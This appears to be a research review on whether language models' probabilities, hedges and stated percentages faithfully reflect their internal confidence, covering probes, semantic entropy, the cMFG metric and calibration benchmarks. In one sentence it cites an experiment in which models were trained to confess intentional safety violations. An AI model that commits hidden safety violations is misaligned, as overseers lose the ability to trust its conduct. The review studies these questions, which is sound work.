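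These methods assume that what the probe learns from its training questions holds for other questions, and that the training labels measure the right thing. The labels can mislead because a model can answer correctly by guessing. Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath's team that a model asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by naming integers at random, and would then appear to know the answer.

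### One wrong answer, repeated

The estimates can disagree, as an invented example shows. Two models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and the share of each answer happens to match the model's underlying probability of giving it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | "Sydney" (4), "It's Sydney" (3), "The capital is Sydney" (3) | "Canberra" (4), "Sydney" (3), "Melbourne" (3) |
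| Probability of the commonest wording | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sampling consistency of that answer | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.57 |
| Is that answer right? | No | Yes |

The most common wording has the same probability in both models, even though Model A names only Sydney. Grouping the replies by meaning shows the difference between the models. It also makes Model A look certain, although it is wrong every time, and Model B look very unsure of a correct answer.

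P(True) could be low or high for Model A. Its training text may have contained many sentences correcting people who think Sydney is the capital, leading it to give "true" a probability of only 0.3 for that claim. It could just as well give 0.95. A probe for correctness might catch the error if the probe's training data included similar errors. A probe for semantic entropy would at best reproduce the entropy of zero.

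Whether a plain "Sydney" is faithful therefore depends on how the model's confidence is estimated. The answer matches the estimate from sampling consistency, but not the P(True) of 0.3. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found such conflicts in real models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimates from hidden states, token probabilities and sampling disagreed substantially about the same reasoning traces.

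### Early evidence of self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic worked mainly with models that had only been pretrained. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These models are now old, but the study presented many of the ideas that later work has tested.

The larger models' probabilities for lettered multiple-choice options were well calibrated, even on a test designed around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the models chose that option too rarely. The models could compare the options, but were much worse at recognising that all the specific answers were wrong.

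P(True) helped predict whether the models' own answers were right. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Judging its own answers was probably harder than judging options written by people, because a model's wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible.

The results for P(IK) show how far such a signal carries over to new subjects. These are AUC values for the largest model, after training on trivia questions alone and after training on the first four tasks in the table:

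| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still separated the arithmetic problems that the model could solve from those it couldn't. It did little better than chance on story completion, where it was low for almost every question. On new tasks, it was often poorly calibrated even where it discriminated well.

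P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. This suggests that P(IK) contains some information about the individual model, though general difficulty may account for much of the score.

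### Calibration before and after post-training

Most questions to a chatbot don't come with lettered options, so Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested the calibration of free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Then they checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models from four families with up to about 70 billion parameters.

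Nearly all the base models (those that have only been pretrained), even very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. This is surprising because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, not for stating how confident it is.

Their explanation is that miscalibration makes a model worse at prediction. Suppose that, over some set of questions, a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. If we treat each question as a choice between the leading answer and everything else, the average penalty is

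−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model had given its leading answers a probability of 0.6, the penalty would have been 0.673. Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement, but the model must then lower the probability of every wording of the leading answer, starting with the first word. It therefore has to represent, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to mean Paris.

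Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible. The rest of the explanation relies on weaker results and on the assumption that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. They tested the explanation by training small add-ons to predict, from a question alone, the spread of answers a base model would give. Models whose add-ons did this well were better calibrated.

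Many of the post-trained assistants were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, was much worse. This fits the explanation, because preference training doesn't use the penalty that pretraining and learning from examples share. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and an old one.

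Step-by-step reasoning also worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making their confidence too low. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. A user who receives a single reply may get one of these, so the calibration of the most common answer isn't quite the same as the calibration of the reply they see.

Post-training may distort a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested assistants trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings, and found that their multiple-choice probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. If a question has two options at 0.95 and 0.05, this change gives 0.76 and 0.24. It lowers the model's confidence in every such answer but keeps the answers ranked in the same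 order, so the training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence while preserving that ranking. They warned that heavier training might do damage that changing the temperature could not repair. Four years later, Yona and colleagues still list preserving the base model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

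Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUC values for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which had to withhold 52% of its right answers, had an AUC at the low end of this range (0.71). Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 refusals, so about one in eight of its remaining answers would be wrong. At an AUC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These figures also depend on how the confidence values are spread, which the AUC doesn't determine. Yona and colleagues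 chose a spread that imitates a chart from Nakkiran's study, and they recommend publishing the whole trade-off between errors and lost answers instead of a single AUC.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate truths from errors perfectly. The AUC values alone can't establish this, since they only show how well existing methods work. Yona and colleagues add that probes for truth often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models were trained to confess to intentional safety violations, but didn't extend this to factual errors. Missing information would explain these results, but so could poor probes and unsuitable training.

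Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models encode the truth and researchers need better probes to find it, but they doubt that one representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts. Their conjecture concerns factual questions and doesn't imply a similar limit elsewhere, as Kadavath's 0.99 for arithmetic illustrates. The practical point holds even if the conjecture is wrong, because a system can only use signals that somebody has learned to extract.

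### A separate direction for sounding unsure

A model could carry useful information about its doubts and still not use it in choosing its words. Ji and colleagues looked for what controls the wording, which they call verbal uncertainty. They asked three assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions, using a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty. A larger model scored how unsure each answer sounded. The researchers then took the questions with the most and the least certain-sounding answers and compared the model's hidden states at the last token of each question:

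direction = average state before uncertain-sounding answers − average state before certain-sounding answers

They scaled this difference to a length of 1 to get a direction in the space of hidden states, then added multiples of it to the hidden states while the model was answering. Adding the direction made the answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction extracted from one set of questions also worked on two other sets, although one of the models, Qwen2.5, responded much less than the rest.

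The correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was moderate at best for the three smaller models, which suggests that their wording did not simply express their uncertainty about the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.59 on the first set of questions, 0.38 on the second and only 0.05 on the third, PopQA. A 70-billion-parameter version averaged 0.60 over the three sets, compared with 0.34 for the smaller one. Many of the false answers had high entropy but confident wording.

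The lowest correlations may partly come from the measurement. The smaller Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions, and a model that refuses every time sounds uncertain but has low semantic entropy. Ji and colleagues accept that such cases aren't real mismatches. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 15% of the same questions and its correlation was still 0.15.

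Verbal uncertainty also helped to detect errors. For the smaller Llama on PopQA, semantic entropy identified false answers with an AUC of 0.71 and verbal uncertainty with 0.62. Combining them gave 0.76, so each contained some information that the other lacked. The wording therefore seems related to the model's uncertainty about the answer, but not simply a copy of it. Steering shows that the direction can change how unsure an answer sounds, but not that all ordinary hedging depends on it. Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make the wording match semantic entropy more closely.

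### Whether these numbers are degrees of belief

If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 replies, does it have a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, of 0.95 that he directed it? Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally, since many of them want to build honest systems and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

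Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a space from descriptions alone, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes of a model's hidden states can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the states contain information about truth, but they needn't be beliefs. A probe could also rely on desires, if the model had them and they happened to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might mark a statement only as true or false, without any degree of confidence.

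Even if models have credences, the usual methods might not measure them. Token probabilities apply to pieces of text, whereas a credence is about a claim. Another method is to sample answers to the same question repeatedly and measure how much they vary. Keeling and Street think that a suitable temperature and sampling method can remove the obvious distortions, but they know of no mechanism that would make this variation reliably reflect a model's credences. Nakkiran's later theory explains why a base model's answer frequencies should match its accuracy, but such calibration doesn't require beliefs, since even a table of how often it has rained on each date can be well calibrated. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration in assistants after preference training.

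Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about finding beliefs inside models. Some sceptics argue that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what training rewards doesn't settle how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they still came to track the truth about some things because it helped. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

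- Accuracy: it is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rephrasing, so that high confidence in "Paris is in France" goes with low confidence in "Paris is not in France".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

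Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found this when they re-examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to detect true statements. The original data contained claims such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original data. Other properties could also coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

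Kadavath's P(IK) has a similar weakness under uniformity. After training on trivia, it predicted well on arithmetic but poorly on story completion. Ji's direction for verbal uncertainty does better, because it carried over between sets of questions and changing it changed what the models wrote. But it represents how unsure an answer will sound, not how likely the answer is to be true. Ji's probes for semantic entropy come closer to measuring the model's uncertainty about its answer, but successful prediction shows only that the information is present in the hidden states. To meet the standard of use, researchers would also have to show that the model relies on that information when it writes.

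## Whether hedges and plain statements track the model's confidence

Researchers can test whether a model's wording matches its confidence without looking at its hidden states. They score how sure an answer sounds and compare that score with how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

### Scoring a sentence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out a version of this test that later studies have built on. They treat a response as a series of claims, each of which may have its own hedge. "Oslo is in Norway, and I think it has about 700,000 people" makes one plain claim and one hedged claim. They score each claim's decisiveness (how sure its wording sounds) from 0 to 1, then estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in it by sampling consistency, using 20 further answers. The faithfulness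 of a claim is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

and a response with several claims gets their average. Suppose a model writes "It was probably 1961", which sounds about 70% sure. If 14 of the 20 further answers are compatible with 1961, the claim scores 1. If all 20 are, it scores 0.7 because the model hedged more than it needed to. If only four are, it scores 0.5 because the model hedged too little.

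A language model judges both halves of the test. It is good at spotting contradictions. In the 2024 study, confidence scores based on the judge's decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. It also scores common phrases much as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared its judge's scores for 16 such phrases with a survey of what people take them to mean. The median person put "probably" at 0.70 and "almost certain" at 0.95, and the judge averaged 0.68 and 0.93. The judge is less accurate at rating how sure a whole passage sounds. On 800 texts of varying length that people had rated for assertiveness, its scores had a correlation of only 0.68 with the average rating. Averages also hide disagreement between readers, since the middle half of the people surveyed put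 "we believe" anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85.

### From single answers to a score for a model

For example, the model's intrinsic confidence was 0.8 on five of the ten invented answers from the first section and 0.4 on the other five. If plain statements have a decisiveness of 1.0, stating every answer plainly leaves gaps of 0.2 and 0.6 between decisiveness and confidence. The average gap is 0.4, so faithfulness is 0.6.

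| Wording | Gap on the five answers at 0.8 | Gap on the five answers at 0.4 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain statements (1.0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same hedge on all (0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Matched wording (0.8 and 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A simple average like this depends on how many hard questions the test contains. If nine of the ten answers had a confidence of 0.8 and only one had 0.4, plain wording would score 0.76, even though the model worded its answers the same way as before. To make models comparable, Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, then average the bins with equal weight. In the invented example, the two confidence levels would count equally, so plain wording would score 0.6 however many answers each level had.

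When a model states every answer without hedging, each answer's faithfulness score equals the model's intrinsic confidence in it, so an answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.1. Averaging these scores evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1 gives a cMFG of 0.5. Yona and her co-authors therefore treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that carries no information about the model's confidence.

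But other uninformative wording can score higher. If a model attached the same hedge to every answer, and it sounded 50% sure, the average gap would be 0.25 and the cMFG would be 0.75. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. This is true if each answer sounds either completely sure or completely unsure, but levels drawn evenly from the whole scale would score about 0.67. A model that almost never hedges would be expected to have a cMFG near 0.5. A cMFG of 0.7 doesn't show that the wording follows the model's confidence unless the model is also more confident in the answers that sound surer.

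### Models with and without instructions to hedge

The 2024 study tested three of Google's Gemini models along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which collects real users' queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even though the highest confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57.

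Yona and colleagues then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Gemini Ultra improved the most, from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four worked examples, two of a confident answer and two of a hedged one, raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. Asking the models for a less specific answer, such as a decade instead of a date, when they were unsure of the details made almost no difference to the scores.

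A model could score 0.70 or more by hedging every answer equally, so plots of decisiveness against confidence are better evidence than the scores alone. For two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others plainly even though their repeated answers conflicted. The study excluded questions that the models declined to answer, which were about 1% with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the instruction to hedge, so cMFG may miss some uncertainty that led to refusals.

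These models are now old, but MetaFaith, a larger 2025 study by Gabrielle Liu, Gal Yona and others, again found that models had difficulty hedging faithfully. According to Liu and Cohan, it also found that methods for matching a model's expressed confidence to its accuracy often made its hedging less faithful. The two aims conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because a hedge would match its accuracy but a firm statement would be faithful to its confidence.

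MetaFaith proposes what it calls metacognitive prompts, which concern the model's awareness of its own uncertainty. An adapted version first tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", then asks it to answer briefly and hedge precisely. Such prompts made hedging more faithful by human standards across different models and tasks, without further training. But they may simply have led the models to hedge more, which would raise the score of a model that had been stating nearly everything firmly. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the prompts gave the models better access to their own confidence.

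In May 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that the best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on cMFG, and concluded that the models' wording was only weakly aligned with their confidence. They gave this range as a summary, without measurements or a citation. It is about the same as the range in the 2024 study and entirely below the 0.75 that a model could get by attaching the same moderate hedge to every answer.

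### Whether a model has its own use for "perhaps"

All these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" differently, for example whenever 90% of its repeated answers agree. It would score badly for faithfulness, but a user who knew the pattern could still interpret the word correctly. If models had such patterns, the poor scores would show only that people and models use the same words differently.

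Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets, which included trivia, science exams, common misconceptions and exercises in spotting false answers. They told the models to hedge precisely and to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence. Another model then picked out the markers and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan counted plain statements as a separate marker and dropped any marker that a model used fewer than ten times.

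For each remaining marker, they calculated what they call marker internal confidence. This is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where the marker appears:

marker internal confidence = sum of intrinsic confidence over sentences with the marker ÷ number of such sentences

Suppose a model uses "perhaps" in three trivia answers, with confidence of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The marker internal confidence of "perhaps" for trivia is the average, 0.9. If the model uses the word consistently, its confidence should also be close to 0.9 the next time it writes "perhaps". If it is 0.6, the error is 0.3.

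Liu and Cohan measured these errors on new questions from the same dataset and on questions from other datasets. They also checked whether markers kept the same order from one dataset to another. If "probably" goes with higher confidence than "might" in trivia, it should do so in science as well. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is always the same and around 0 if there is no relationship. These are the results for six of the models:

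| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Rank correlation, plain statements included | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

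The 13 models' errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and from 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks, and every model had a larger error across tasks. Someone who learned what GPT-5's markers meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another kind by an average of 0.26.

The smaller errors within a task don't necessarily mean that the markers are informative. If a model's confidence is close to 0.9 on nearly every question in a dataset, guessing 0.9 for every marker will produce small errors. To be useful, the markers would have to correspond to clearly different levels of confidence, and mostly they didn't. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of marker values within each dataset by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. The averages ran from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's was 0.16, so if its markers had an average value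 of 0.8, the standard deviation would be only about 0.13. The models' intrinsic confidence varied much more, generally over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

The markers of one model show why a user can't carry a meaning from one subject to another. These are the marker internal confidence values for Qwen3 32B on three of the datasets:

| Marker | Obscure trivia (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | School science (SciQ) |
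|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

In trivia answers, "possibly" meant that about half of the repeated answers agreed, and it indicated less confidence than "probably", as a reader would expect. But "possibly" in a science answer indicated much more confidence than "probably" in a trivia answer. A reader who learned from trivia that "possibly" meant even odds would seriously underestimate the model's confidence in science. Qwen3 32B was one of the more stable models, with an average error of 0.13 across tasks.

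The markers' values seem to depend heavily on how easy the questions are. For seven of the 13 models, the average correlation between a marker's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was above 0.6. On easy questions, a model gives nearly the same answer every time but still hedges some of those answers, so even the hedges that express the most doubt go with high confidence.

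### Why the order of the markers is less stable than it looks

With plain statements included, most of the models had rank correlations of at least 0.68, which suggests that the order of their markers was fairly consistent. But a single marker that nearly always ranks first can make the whole order look stable.

Suppose a model makes plain statements and uses four hedges. In trivia, their order from most to least confident is plain statements, "likely", "I think", "perhaps", "might". In science, the order is plain statements, "I think", "might", "likely", "perhaps". The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5. Without plain statements it is exactly 0, so the order of the hedges in trivia doesn't help predict their order in science. The correlation of 0.5 comes entirely from plain statements ranking above the hedges in both subjects.

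The rank correlation also fell for 11 of the 13 models when Liu and Cohan removed plain statements from the comparison. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it went from 0.86 to 0.39, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. The exceptions were Qwen3 1.7B, which hardly changed at 0.78, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Those two models kept their hedges in a fairly stable order, so some models might have their own scale. But a reader can't tell from a stable order how much confidence each hedge represents, and Llama 3.3 70B's average error across tasks was still 0.21.

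Plain statements didn't always have the highest value, either. On school science questions, the value was 0.74 for GPT-5's plain statements and 0.81 for answers with "most likely", so a reader who trusted the plain statements more would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt adapted from MetaFaith on four models. The prompt is known to make hedges more faithful when they are interpreted as people read them, but it made the models' own marker values less distinct. The spread of these values narrowed in all four models, for example from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models generally had lower errors than smaller ones, but their marker values were often closer together. Within that narrow range, the larger models' values tended to form several groups, which suggests that these models distinguish a few rough levels of confidence instead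 of giving each phrase its own.

### What these tests leave open

Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge, so their results are limited evidence about ordinary conversations. A model may add a "likely" just to comply, and its unprompted hedges could be rarer but more informative. The models also gave short answers in English, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The results may not hold for a long report, where a writer can express doubt by listing alternatives or explaining what is missing.

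Both studies estimated confidence from the consistency of sampled answers, so they don't independently confirm each other on that point. Another estimate could have changed which hedges counted as faithful, as with the answer "Sydney" in the previous section.

The judge may also have narrowed the differences between markers. Liu and Cohan left the hedge in each sentence when they asked the judge whether it was consistent with the model's other answers. "It may have been 1961" is harder to contradict than "It was 1961", so weak hedges could have received higher confidence than the underlying claims deserved. The method for finding markers also had flaws. It counted "often" as one of GPT-5's markers in a sentence about colder oceans being hostile to algae, where the word describes frequency rather than confidence. These problems could explain some of the overlap, but they don't easily explain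 why one word's value changed so much between subjects.

### Putting a known probability into words

Models might hedge badly because they can't use their own confidence when they write, or because they can't match words to a given level of confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) examined the second possibility. They gave nine models probability forecasts from an imaginary prediction system and asked the models to describe them, so the models' own knowledge of the subject hardly mattered.

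Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities for the same event, such as a flood. The researchers used ten settings for the most probable value, from 0.05 to 0.95, and ten for a concentration parameter that controlled how tightly the numbers clustered, which gave 100 kinds of forecast. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers repeated this in six contexts, including cancer diagnosis, gambling and restaurant recommendations, and at ten temperatures, with ten runs of each.

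They scored whether the phrases were in the right order. If a model called a probability of 0.55 "likely" and one of 0.75 "unlikely", that pair counted against it. They multiplied the result by a penalty for leaving phrases unused:

score = (correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs) × (log of phrases used ÷ log of 7)

The score includes only pairs in which the model used two different phrases, and ties count as half. The researchers call it calibration, but it measures order, not what a phrase means to anyone. A model that chose phrases at random would score about 0.5 before the penalty. A model that used only three phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.56.

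For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, followed by the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with 0.78. The lowest score was 0.18, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-5.4 also used the same phrases every time it was given the same forecast. In a separate check against ranges that experts assign to the phrases, its average error was 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven other models. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

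The models scored much lower on describing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.37, and the models mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Some of this is due to the scoring, which ranked forecasts by the concentration parameter and not by how spread out the numbers were. A forecast centred on 0.05 with a concentration of 50 has a standard deviation of about 0.035, while one centred on 0.5 with a concentration of 150 has 0.041. A model that looked at the numbers could reasonably call the first forecast more certain, but the scoring would count that as a mistake. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54, both still far below GPT-5.4's 0.96 for likelihood.

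Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the models the most probable value and the concentration directly, instead of making them work these out from the list. No model's scores improved, so they concluded that the difficulty was in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic. This could help explain bad hedging in the smaller models, since a model that can't describe a probability of 0.7 when someone supplies it is unlikely to describe its own confidence of 0.7 correctly. GPT-5.4, however, could match likelihood phrases to numbers when it had a fixed list to choose from. If such a model still hedged its own answers badly, a lack of suitable words would probably not be the reason. But the studies of faithfulness described above didn't include GPT-5.4, and choosing from a list when asked is easier than detecting in the middle of an answer that a hedge is needed.

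### What a reader can infer from a hedge or its absence

Yona and colleagues think "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They consider this achievable in principle because the wording has to match only the model's own state, not the facts. A good hedge would also show where the doubt comes from, for example whether the question was ambiguous or the model lacked the information. The hedges in these tests don't reliably show whether the model is likely to repeat its answer, let alone why it is uncertain.

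How much a plain statement tells a reader depends on how often the model would have hedged if it had been unsure. Bayes' rule makes this exact, if we divide answers into those the model is sure of and those it isn't:

odds that it is sure, given a plain statement = odds beforehand × P(plain | sure) ÷ P(plain | unsure)

If the model never hedges, both probabilities are 1 and the plain statement leaves the odds unchanged. This was true of all five models in the 2024 study when they were given an ordinary prompt. The absence of a hedge was therefore no evidence of these models' confidence, though readers might reasonably treat it as evidence when a person is speaking. Liu and Cohan told all their models to hedge, so their results don't show whether newer models hedge without being told to.

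Asking a model to hedge can make its plain statements somewhat more informative, but if the relationship between wording and confidence is weak, the wording should change a reader's view of any single answer only a little. Suppose a model is sure of half its answers, and it states 60% of those plainly and 40% of the others. If an answer is stated plainly, the probability that the model is sure of it rises from 50% to 60%.

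When a user has asked a model for hedges and puts several similar questions to it, they can reasonably check the hedged answers first, because the difference between hedged and plain answers was the most stable part of most models' usage. There is much less evidence that "probably" signals more confidence than "possibly", or that either word means the same in a medical answer as in a history answer. Weak hedges may deserve more attention than firm wording, since Liu and Cohan found that the worst mismatches, on a human reading, were concentrated among markers that went with high confidence. They suggest that models use these markers automatically, while the weaker ones reflect more genuine doubt. To find out how strongly a model favours a particular answer, a user can ask the question again in several new conversations and compare the replies.

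## Stated percentages, "I don't know" and visible reasoning

A model produces a percentage such as "70%" by sampling words, as it produces any other text. The number isn't a readout of the probabilities inside the network and may not match them. Still, 70% should mean the same on any subject, whereas Qwen3 32B's "possibly" accompanied very different levels of confidence in trivia and in science.

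### Percentages near the top of the scale

Three studies compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a model could state calibrated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that simply asking for a probability could yield a meaningful estimate. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to do better, according to the summary in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

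Stated percentages often cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two bands more than 80% of the time, although only 72% of its answers were right.

Stated percentages bunched in a narrow range can still rank answers. Suppose the model in the invented ten-answer example had stated 95% for the five answers it favoured more strongly and 85% for the other five. The AUC would still be 0.71, but the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.3. A user who knew this model well could learn to treat 85% as a warning, but anyone else would find it reassuring.

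Some recent models still give confidence scores within a narrow range. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale for nearly all its answers. Its average rating was about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

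ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its real estimate. Someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

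The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so doing worse than the guesser doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. A model that says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. However, a perfectly calibrated model can't have an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's higher score means its numbers were misleading. Nearly all its numbers were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was right more often when it stated higher confidence, though it tended to be underconfident.

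Even a strong model can overestimate its chances of solving harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

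The probabilities were more useful for ranking. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it had rated below 60% and 3 of the 8 it had rated from 80% to 89%, and the AUC was 0.71. The AUC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, several of which shared a method. The model was also predicting its success before it tried the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. It also chose the problems itself, so it probably tended to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

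All these studies compared stated percentages with accuracy, so they don't show whether the percentages matched the models' internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* did make that comparison, and also found that the percentages could be useful for ranking despite poor calibration.

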